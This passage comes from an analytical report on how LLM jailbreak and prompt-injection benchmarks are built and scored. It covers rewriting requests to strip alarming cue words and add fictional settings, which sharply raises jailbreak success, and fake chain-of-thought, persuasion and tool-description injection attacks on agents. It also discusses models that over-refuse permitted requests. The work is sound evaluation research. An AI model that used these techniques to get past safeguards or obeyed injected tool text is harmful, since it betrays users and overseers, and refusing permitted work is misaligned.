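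Testers can also change the mix of attacks by choosing which probes to run. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used 35 garak probes in seven categories to compare reasoning models with other models. Malware generation had four probes and adversarial suffixes had only one, so the suffix result is weak evidence about suffix attacks in general.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, of which 58 concern security, 42 legal compliance, 30 harmful or offensive content, 14 a company's brand and 2 custom tests. The other 11 use existing datasets, including HarmBench and CyberSecEval, so their results are not independent of the originals. One plugin tests a form of service disruption, in which an attacker exhausts a reasoning model's computing resources. The audit's finding that nobody has a standard test for service disruption is therefore true of the six benchmarks but not of all public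 tools.

Most of Promptfoo's plugins define what might go wrong, such as a leaked medical record or discriminatory housing advice. Separate components called strategies control how the attack is delivered. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, most users need only two strategies, and both adapt to the target during the run. The number of plugins is therefore a poor guide to how often a run uses role-play, encoding or any other technique. A tester would have to classify the prompts sent during the run to find out.

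## Whether library prompts test what they claim to test

Sorting a library's prompts by attack family doesn't show whether each prompt is a fair test. Most libraries build their attacks from plain seed prompts. If these are unnaturally blunt, nearly identical or not harmful, success rates will be misleading for every family that uses them, perhaps more for some than for others.

### Cue words and near-duplicates

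In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) identified the most frequent words and short phrases across AdvBench and HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours. Both work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Many of the words and phrases were what they call triggering cues, which openly signal bad intent. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught", become negative only in a harmful request. They argue that a model can do well on these lists just by recognising alarming words, whereas real attackers, even unskilled ones, hide their purpose.

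The counts show that cues are common, but they don't give the share of requests that contain one. The paper also has no sample of real attacks for comparison, so its claim about how attackers write is plausible but untested. Chat logs like those used in *WildTeaming at Scale* could be used to test it.

The evidence of repetition is stronger. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to represent each request's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how similar every pair was, with 1 as the maximum. According to *The AI Safety Illusion* (2026), their summary of the work, over 70% of AdvBench's 520 requests have a similarity above 0.9 with at least one other request, and more than 11% have one above 0.99.

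The same check was run on equally large samples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. For HarmBench, 84% of requests were unique, compared with 96.5% of the problems in its own GSM8K sample. Comparing requests with mathematics problems exaggerates the repetition, because short commands that begin with the same few verbs look alike even when they ask for different things. But HarmBench's requests are also short commands, so the format can't explain most of AdvBench's repetition.

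### How duplicates distort a success rate

Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, using a threshold of 0.9. This cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 207 but removed none of HarmBench's 200. If exactly 70% of AdvBench's requests had a near-duplicate, 156 were unique and the other 364 fell into 51 groups, averaging about seven requests each.

Suppose that a model always responds in the same way to every request in a group. A success rate from N requests in groups of size n_g is then only as precise as one from

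N² / Σ n_g²

independent requests. For AdvBench this comes to about 98. It is lower than 207 because the large groups dominate the average. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to about 10.

Real models are less consistent than that. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, gave 20 models 115 ambiguous requests, each worded five ways. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the requests, answered all five unsafely for 21%, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers for 25%. Some of the mixed results may be due to chance, since most of the models ran at settings that add randomness. Near-duplicates therefore provide some extra information, but the effective size of AdvBench is probably much closer to 98 than to 520.

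Duplicates also give some wordings extra weight. On the same assumptions, the 51 groups hold 70% of AdvBench's requests but only a quarter of its distinct ones. If a model refused every request in those groups and answered half of the others, the attack success rate would be 15% on the full list and 38% on the list without duplicates. Reporting each attack family separately doesn't solve this version of the weighting problem, because every family uses the same repeated requests. Golchin and Wetter tested models only on the shorter list, so their results don't show how much duplicates change success rates in practice.

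### Removing the cues

To find out whether models respond to cues or to harmful aims, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite every request, guided by eight hand-written examples. GPT-5.1 replaced cue words with neutral or descriptive ones and moved real people and institutions into fictional settings. The rewrites were meant to keep the harmful aim and all the relevant details.

GPT-5.1 also judged the responses on two five-point scales, one for how unsafe a response was in relation to the aim of the original request and one for how usable its details would be in the real world. A rewritten request succeeded only if the response fell in the top three levels on both scales. For the original requests, only the safety scale applied. The table gives the success rates with one rewriting of each request.

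| Model | AdvBench: original | AdvBench: rewritten | HarmBench: original | HarmBench: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
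| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Mean | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

The same thing happened on StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method. Golchin and Wetter removed 25 requests that came from AdvBench and replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4. The method raised the mean success rate on the remaining 288 requests from 3.5% to 88.1%. After GPT-5.1 revised the failed requests for a few more rounds, the success rate reached at least 90% for every model on all three lists.

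A model's score on the original requests was also a poor guide to how it ranked on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safest on the original HarmBench requests and least safe on the rewritten ones. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two results is about 0.2 on AdvBench, −0.1 on HarmBench and 0.4 on StrongREJECT. Many of the rewritten rates are too close together to rank reliably, which would weaken any correlation.

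Golchin and Wetter conclude that cues largely drive the refusals. Their experiment can't establish this, because each rewriting both changed the vocabulary and added a fictional setting. Fiction is an old and effective jailbreak, and it might have raised the success rates even with every cue word left in place. Testing each change separately would show how much it contributes. Researchers could also send harmless requests that contain the same alarming words. If models mostly react to the words, they should refuse many of those requests too.

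The judging also leaves some doubt. On 100 sampled responses, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, more often than the experts agreed with each other. But one verdict was far more common than the other in this sample. If nine in ten responses were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would also score 90%. Still, errors would have to be very common to turn a rate near 4% into one near 88%, so they can't account for most of the increase.

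HarmBench's requests are seed prompts for attack methods to work on, and a good method is expected to raise the success rate. It is therefore fair to defend the list by saying that its requests were never meant to be finished attacks. This defence doesn't extend to a developer who sends the requests unchanged and reports the refusals as evidence that a model is safe against attackers.

Blunt seed prompts can also distort comparisons between attack families. A role-play template usually leaves the request's wording intact, so the cue words still reach the model. Rephrasing may remove those words, and encoding hides them. Blunt prompts could therefore make rephrasing and encoding look stronger, relative to role-play, than they would on subtler requests.

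### Requests that break no rule

Cue words may make a model look safer than it is, but requests that aren't really harmful make it look less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues found many such requests in a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. The comparison used 160 seed prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. When Chu and colleagues sent the prompts without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

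Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many asked for nothing objectionable, which suggests that the prompts were poor tests rather than that the models were very unsafe. The adult content category, for instance, included questions about how to use dating apps and how paid websites handle subscriptions.

They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI usage policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Most of the ten asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. A model that answers yes and asks for more information has not produced any campaign material. Some prompts also left out the word "political" and could equally have been about a marketing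 campaign. In the sample answers from Llama 3 that Chu and colleagues published, the model refused the one prompt that clearly broke the policy.

Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly banned them. A model that followed the policy perfectly could have produced a similar figure. If it refused the one clear violation and answered everything else, a judge that counted every answer as a violation would give a success rate of 90%. If it also refused the seven borderline prompts, the rate would be 20%. So the category's rate could vary by 70 points depending on how strictly a model treats borderline prompts, even if the model never clearly breaks the policy.

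More generally, suppose that a share h of a category's prompts are truly harmful, and that the model answers those at a rate p and all the others every time. The reported success rate is then

h·p + (1 − h)

Suppose only 30% of the prompts in one category are harmful, and the model answers 10% of those and all of the harmless ones. It would answer 73% of the prompts in that category. In a second category, where every prompt is harmful and the model answers half, the rate would be 50%. A developer who trusted these figures would start with the first category, even though the model answers only one in ten of its harmful requests.

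This error also undermines comparisons between attacks. A prompt that succeeds without a jailbreak provides little evidence about any jailbreak applied to it. The Resilience Gap used by MLCommons leaves out such successes, but it can make a system look unusually strong in a category full of harmless prompts.

### Keeping only unambiguous harms

One remedy is to leave out every request that a reasonable developer might allow. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, takes this approach with 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The researchers wanted each request to be "single-use", meaning that the information would be useful only for causing harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the requests, and the researchers encouraged it to use the same mix of sentence types in every category so that differences in grammar wouldn't affect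 comparisons.

Hollinsworth and colleagues were particularly concerned about dual-use requests, where an innocent question would get much the same information. Their example is a StrongREJECT prompt that asks for a program to post hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", it becomes an ordinary programming question, which ChatGPT answered in detail. An attack that rephrases requests will do very well on prompts like this, although it may only have turned a forbidden request into a permitted one.

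The researchers who built ClearHarm report that many jailbreaks that had seemed very effective on older lists were much less effective on ClearHarm. *STACK* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found much lower success rates on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT for several attacks, including one based on persuasive rephrasing. Ambiguous requests in the older lists could explain this. But ClearHarm also covers different subjects, and developers may train models to refuse weapons requests more firmly than others. A fairer test would compare single-use and dual-use requests on the same subject.

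For FAR.AI's next effort, a 2026 leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues wrote 180 technical requests that are harmful because of the information they seek and another 180 that openly state a harmful purpose (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Two experts reviewed each technical request and considered, among other things, whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The experts mostly agreed on biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber attacks. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives. The same procedures in those fields often have legitimate uses in industry or teaching, so even specialists can't always tell from the request alone whether answering it would be wrong.

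An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in a subject if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests, 36 from each list. It therefore needed at least 18 successes on each list, and couldn't qualify just by hiding an openly stated purpose.

ClearHarm, a library limited to unambiguous harms, has no requests about hate speech, self-harm or fraud, partly because developers legitimately draw the line in different places on some subjects. Its results therefore can't show whether a model is weak in those areas, which matter more to most companies than nuclear weapons do.

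### Small and noisy lists

Even a list of well-written requests may be too short to measure success rates precisely. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the common lists have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Individual categories have fewer prompts, so their intervals are wider. For eight successes out of ten, about the rate Chu and colleagues reported for political activities, the same method gives an interval from 44% to 97%.

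These intervals are also valid only if future requests resemble the ones on the list. Beyer and colleagues doubt that they will, because the lists consist mostly of short, repetitive requests in English. They also find ambiguous items, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They want lists to include only content that most developers consider harmful, so that models don't lose points for answering questions their developers chose to allow.

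Researchers often shorten the lists further. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and say that many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all. Two papers can therefore report results on the same benchmark with few prompts in common. If a 50-prompt selection from AdvBench drew heavily on its large groups of near-duplicates, it might test only a handful of different aims.

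There is also a case for short lists. With default settings, the GCG search runs the target model 256,000 times for each request, so many university groups could not run it on a list ten times as long. A short list is enough when the effect is large. For example, tests on 50 requests showed that attacks tailored to each model can succeed nearly every time. In general tests of ability, a model's results on 100 carefully chosen questions can closely approximate its score on more than 15,000.

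These reasons justify using a short list to show that an attack works, but not to rank ten categories of harm, where the differences are smaller and each category may have only a few prompts.

### What crude prompts can show

The best defence of crude prompts is that they give a lower bound on a model's weakness with little effort. If a model gives harmful help to someone who asks bluntly, nobody needs a clever attack to show that it is unsafe. Grok 4 did this for 36% of HarmBench's requests. The defence holds only if the requests are harmful, and many in Chu and colleagues' list were not. A lower bound near zero is also little evidence that a model is safe, since GPT-4o's rate on HarmBench was 0.5% but reached 89% after one rewriting.

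A more serious objection to Golchin and Wetter is that removing the cues may change the request. Someone who asks how to do something without getting caught wants help evading detection, so deleting that phrase could remove part of the harm. A stated purpose can matter in the same way. A locksmith may explain how a lock works to a student but refuse to explain it to someone who has just said they plan a burglary. On this view, a model behaves sensibly when it refuses the prompt with the cues and answers the one without them.

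Golchin and Wetter anticipate part of this. Their judge compared each response with the original aim and counted it only if the details would be usable in the real world. But a developer may allow an answer that could be used for harm, such as the program for posting on social media. Whether the model has failed depends on whether the information itself is harmful or only the declared purpose is, a distinction that AdvBench and HarmBench don't make.

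Uppaal and colleagues come closer to doing so. Each of their 115 sets contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, so a tester can see whether a model changes its answer when only the stated intent changes. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often overall, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe on all three versions of a task. Testers could not have seen this difference with a list of unrelated prompts. The models stayed safe more consistently on requests for plans and procedures than on requests for explanations or help with a fault. That fits the idea that models react to overt signs of danger, although the harm in an explanation may also be harder to recognise.

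A direct test would apply Golchin and Wetter's rewriting to ClearHarm or to FAR.AI's technical requests, which are meant to ask for information that is harmful whatever the stated purpose. If attack success rates rose as steeply there, the models' refusals would depend on surface features such as wording and setting. If they barely rose, much of the increase on AdvBench and HarmBench probably came from requests that become acceptable once the bad intention is gone.

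## Whether falling success rates mean stronger models

Even a well-written attack becomes a weaker test once it is public, because developers can train their next model on it. When its success rate then falls, the model may have become harder to attack in general, or it may only have learned to resist the published attacks.

### How a library ages

A hypothetical library starts with 100 role-play attacks. Its maintainers add 100 encoding attacks in the second year, 100 injections in the third and nothing in the fourth. Each family succeeds 40% of the time in its first year, while developers train against it, and 2% of the time after that.

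| Year | Role-play | Encoding | Injection | All attacks | Newest family's share of bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 40% | | 21% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 40% | 15% | 91% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 33% |

The overall rate falls from 40% to 2%, but an attack family that nobody has added yet would still succeed 40% of the time in year 4. The apparent weak spot moves from role-play to encoding to injection only because the maintainers added them in that order. A developer who fixes the model's weakness to the most successful family each year will always be working on the newest one.

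One real class of attack has followed a similar course. An early version of OpenAI's attacker model found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's own reasoning. According to *GPT-Red*, these attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI had used successive attacker models to train every production model since GPT-5.3. The finished GPT-Red could still break nearly all of those models up to GPT-5.5, so their resistance to earlier attackers had not carried over to this stronger one.

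Success rates can also fall when nobody has trained against the library. People often build a library by keeping attacks that broke existing models. A new model of equal strength will usually fail less often on that library, because the attacks were chosen for breaking the older models. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a safety report published with a new model) shows that Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, succeeded in 12.71% of attempts on coding tasks against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5. But Gray Swan had trained Shade partly on Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

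A change in the models under test can have the same effect. This is one reason Maple and colleagues caution against interpreting the fall in the MLCommons Resilience Gap between versions as a gain in safety.

### How well benchmarks protect themselves

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 language-model benchmarks on five aspects of reliability, including longevity, or protection against going out of date. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, each with a severity from 0 to 1. They assume that each failure will happen unless the benchmark's makers take precautions, and award points for the risk those precautions remove.

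For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, restricts such runs, and McGregor and colleagues estimate that this cuts the likelihood of failure from 1 to 0.3. AILuminate therefore earns

(0.8 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56

points, while WinoGrande, a public reasoning test without the restriction, earns none.

AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, six scored zero, and the median was 5.5. The public version of ARC-AGI scored only 9, and Anthropic's 2022 collection of red-team attacks scored 5.

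These scores measure the precautions taken against aging, not how fast a benchmark aged. McGregor and colleagues looked for a link between precautions and aging in seven benchmarks. The private ARC-AGI test lasted longer than the others, but they call the sample far too small to draw conclusions. The severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and AILuminate, the top scorer, shares at least one author with BenchRisk. The low scores are still a good reason to expect most public benchmarks to age quickly, since their makers have done little to prevent it.

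### Low scores on old tests, successes on new ones

A test is saturated when nearly all systems score close to its limit and it no longer separates them. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that its standard test of forbidden content "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes in safety, and it introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks. According to the GPT-5.6 card, this set concentrates on cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The next model will therefore tend to score higher on it even if it is no better overall, for the same reason that Sonnet 5 had an advantage over Sonnet 4.6 against Shade.

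Tests of prompt injection have saturated too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models had saturated most public injection benchmarks, including Agent Red Teaming (ART), a set of attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition. Anthropic has since replaced ART with a newer Gray Swan set, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

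Claude Opus 4.8 was close to the limit on ART, but its results on other tests were very different. "Thinking" here means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test of Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| One-week bug bounty, 11 scenarios | 0.19% | |
| IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Shade on coding tasks, with thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 scenarios |
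| Shade on coding tasks, without thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 scenarios |

Shade's 200 attempts per scenario help explain why it broke so many scenarios, but not why its success rate per attempt was so high. Sonnet 5 matched Opus 4.8 in the bug bounty, at 0.19%, and was comparable on ART. But Shade broke only seven of the 40 coding scenarios on Sonnet 5 with thinking on, so there was a large difference between the two models that the easier tests did not show.

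The IPI benchmark still separates models well. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports attack success rates within 15 attempts that range from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol, were at 30.4% and 20.0%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection put the three in the opposite order, at 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. The OpenAI figures are close together and use a different measure, but a buyer relying on them would still choose Luna, the model that did worst on the IPI benchmark.

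### Three explanations for a low score

An old attack library may have a low success rate against a model because the model resists attacks in general, because it has learned the attacks in the library, or because it refuses anything that looks like an attack. These explanations predict different results on other prompts.

| Explanation | Attack families left out of training | New variants of listed attacks | Harmless prompts in the same form |
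|---|---|---|---|
| General robustness | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Model answers |
| Training on listed attacks | Often succeed | Succeed if the model learned particular prompts, fail if it learned the family | Model usually answers |
| Refusing anything that looks like an attack | Fail unless they look ordinary | Mostly fail | Model often refuses |

Real models will be mixtures of the three. For instance, a model that reacts to cue words in plain requests may have learned them from a public list. Outsiders rarely know which attack families a developer left out of training, so they have to rely on attacks collected after the model was finished.

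The GPT-5.6 results are the most informative comparison of this kind. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, the model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On the IPI benchmark, whose attacks came from human contestants, Sol's failure rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, close to GPT-5.5's 20.8%. This fits a gain that was mostly specific to GPT-Red's attacks. But the 0.05% is for direct injections and the IPI attacks are indirect, so the gain may instead be specific to direct attacks. The IPI comparison also comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A better test would run human and GPT-Red attacks of the same type on both models.

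Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in two tests. Its failure rate within 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark was 2.0%, down from 5.5%, and Shade's attack success rate on coding tasks with thinking fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. These results suggest a broader improvement, but Gray Swan supplied the attacks for both tests and shares competition data with developers.

### Refusals and missing replies

A model can also score well by not replying. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tree search broke Fable 5 on 5.0% of requests and Opus 4.8 on 8.5%. But Fable 5 replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came from replying less often.

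The same adjustment made little difference for persuasion. Among answered prompts, the rates were 0.7% for Fable 5 and 3.1% for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 was better at resisting the persuasive requests it answered.

A missing reply stops the attacker, so it counts as protection. Whether the protection is worth having depends on how often the model also ignores harmless requests, which a library of attacks can't measure. OpenAI similarly notes in *GPT-Red* that a model can look safer by refusing more or becoming less capable.

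Anthropic tested its coding agent on both 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones on sensitive subjects, such as scanning a website for vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 97.3% of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of the permitted ones, so it refused more of both.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its general readiness to refuse. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a request seems suspicious enough, and that suspicion follows a normal distribution of the same width for each kind of request. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

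d′ = z(share of malicious requests refused) − z(share of permitted requests refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If every permitted request without help was a refusal, d′ is about 2.7 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.8 for Sonnet 5. Nearly all of the rise in refusals is therefore consistent with a lower threshold for refusing, not better judgement.

Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the permitted ones, which gives a d′ of about 4.1. On malicious requests alone, it would rank below Sonnet 5, although it was much better at telling the two kinds apart. With only 61 requests of each kind, small differences in d′ mean little, but the difference between these two models is large.

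### Replacing the attacks

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated the renewal of a test set. For single-message tests, they ran four published attack methods on four small open-weight models, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and kept the 500 resulting prompts that broke the most models. Against ten models not used in the selection, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the same pool.

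The selected prompts made a harder test but separated models less well. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and found 71.1% of pairs with the selected prompts and 86.7% with the random ones. The selected prompts did worse because prompts that nearly always succeed leave little room for models to differ. A selection that picked the best prompts for each request reached 73.3% success and separated 84.4% of the pairs.

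Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the test without reusing any of its prompts. They compared the two rankings of the ten models with Kendall's tau, which for 45 pairs of models is

τ = 1 − 2d/45

where d is the number of pairs that change order. The rebuilt test gave a τ of 0.822, so only four pairs changed places. Over five changes to the construction, including a larger test and the removal of one family of models from the selection stage, τ averaged 0.893.

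Maintainers can therefore replace every prompt and keep nearly the same ranking. But the rebuilt test used the same requests and the same four attack methods, so it provides new variants rather than new families of attack. A model trained to resist those methods could do well on both versions. Zhang and colleagues also did not test harmless prompts, and suggest that Llama 2 7B did relatively well because it is overcautious.

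In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that replacing prompts may not be enough. They suspect that a model can improve its score by learning a benchmark's format, even if it has never seen the items. They have not tested this, and they mostly discuss benchmarks of hacking skill, where an ageing benchmark makes agents look more capable. As a historical example, they cite intrusion detection, where researchers used datasets for over a decade even though these had become obsolete within two years.

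One proposal is for security benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Testers would keep some tasks fixed for comparisons over time and update others to reflect current threats. The organisers of the 2026 competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* plan something similar, with new scenarios and models every quarter. They are unlikely to run short of attacks soon, because successful attacks on every model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. The count includes near-copies, though.

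The Sonnet 5 card gives results on both ART and the IPI benchmark, which links scores on the old test to scores on the new one. Without such an overlap, a change in the test can be mistaken for a change in the model. In the June card, Opus 4.8 refused 95.2% of the malicious coding requests and Sonnet 5 refused 92.4%. In the July card, Sonnet 5's figure was the same but Opus 4.8's had fallen to 89.4%, below Sonnet 5's. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations with one that counts even partial help as harmful, so older scores are again a poor baseline.

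### The value of old attacks

Software developers keep tests for bugs they have already fixed, in case a later version brings them back. Saturated attack suites can catch regressions in the same way. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This increase is easy to see because the older model almost never failed.

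Old attack families can also become effective again. The persuasion method that Franco used, which dates from 2024, succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 tests used a different attacker model, which may account for some of the rise. But Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise. A maintainer who had dropped persuasion from the library after the Fable 5 result would have missed the rise.

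Blocking public attacks also gives real protection against people who copy them. The attackers Google described in January 2025 tried published jailbreaks on Gemini and failed. Newer tests, though, often give attackers advantages they would lack in a real attack. Contestants in the 2026 competition could read the conversation before writing their injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

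The protection may not extend to attackers who adapt, since it did not for most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that training makes injections much harder but warns that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

Maintainers could make old suites more useful by recording when each attack family became public, so that readers can compare families at the same age. In the hypothetical library, all three families succeed 40% of the time in their first year and 2% in their second, so comparing them at the same age would not single out any of them as a weak spot.

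## Whether findings survive a change of entry point or judge

Attack families compared at the same age still differ in other ways. Some attacks arrive in a user's message and others through a tool, and a judge may assess some kinds of response more accurately than others. Researchers can measure the effect of the entry point or the judge by changing only that part of the test.

### The same text in two places

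An agent reads a tool's description, which explains what the tool does, before choosing which tool to use. After calling the tool, it reads the output the tool returns. AgentDojo's standard attacks arrive in outputs, but someone who controls a tool can also put an attack in its description.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave AgentDojo's agents a tool that the attacker controls. They put the same hostile text in either the tool's output or its description, and kept the user's task, the attacker's goal, the other tools and the success check fixed. They ran 6,830 attacks on 13 models across all four of AgentDojo's task groups, and the rates below are averages over those groups.

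| Model | Success through outputs | Success through descriptions | Weakest tasks, outputs | Weakest tasks, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | Messaging | Messaging |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | Messaging | Travel |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | Messaging | Travel |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | Messaging | Messaging |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% | Messaging | Messaging |
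| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | Messaging | Messaging |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | Travel | Travel |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | Messaging | Travel |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | Messaging | Banking |
| Mistral Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | Messaging | Travel |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.7% | Banking | Banking |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | Messaging | Messaging |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | None | Travel |

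Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%) change order between the two entry points. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash is second safest when attacked through outputs but least safe when attacked through descriptions, while GPT-4.1 goes from second least safe to third safest. The rankings of fuzzers shifted in much the same way when researchers changed only the fuzzers' starting files.

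The entry point also affects where a model looks weakest. Messaging is the weakest group of tasks for ten of the 12 models that failed at all through outputs, but for only five of the 13 that failed through descriptions. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 through outputs would start with messaging, where 24 of 25 attacks succeeded, though only one of the 25 succeeded through descriptions.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 are involved in 16 of the 35 reversals. Without them, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) change order. Some of those reversals mean little, since Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small are only 0.3 points apart through outputs. The split-half check that Madadi and colleagues used on fuzzing benchmarks would show how many pairs change order by chance when the entry point stays the same.

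Sakib and colleagues also calculated how much risk a tester misses by using outputs alone. For each model, they took the higher of the two success rates in each group of tasks, averaged these, and subtracted the average rate through outputs. The mean difference is 9.1 points, but the median is 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4) account for most of the mean, which falls to 2.1 without them. Testing outputs alone therefore gives roughly the right worst-case rate for most of these models, though it often ranks them in the wrong order. Testing descriptions alone would miss about 15 points on average.

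### What else changes with the entry point

Moving the text also changes whether the model sees it. An agent always reads a tool's description, but it reads the output only if it calls the tool. None of the 403 attacks through outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4. The model may have ignored the hostile text or seldom called the tool, and the success rate doesn't show which. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026), another study based on AgentDojo, separately records whether the inserted text appeared in the tool messages shown to the model.

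The wording may also suit one entry point better than the other. Sakib and colleagues used a single template, which presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step before using the tool. That makes sense in a tool's description but less so in its output, which arrives after the tool has run. Using identical text is a fair way to isolate the effect of the entry point, but not to estimate how dangerous each one is, because a real attacker would adapt the wording.

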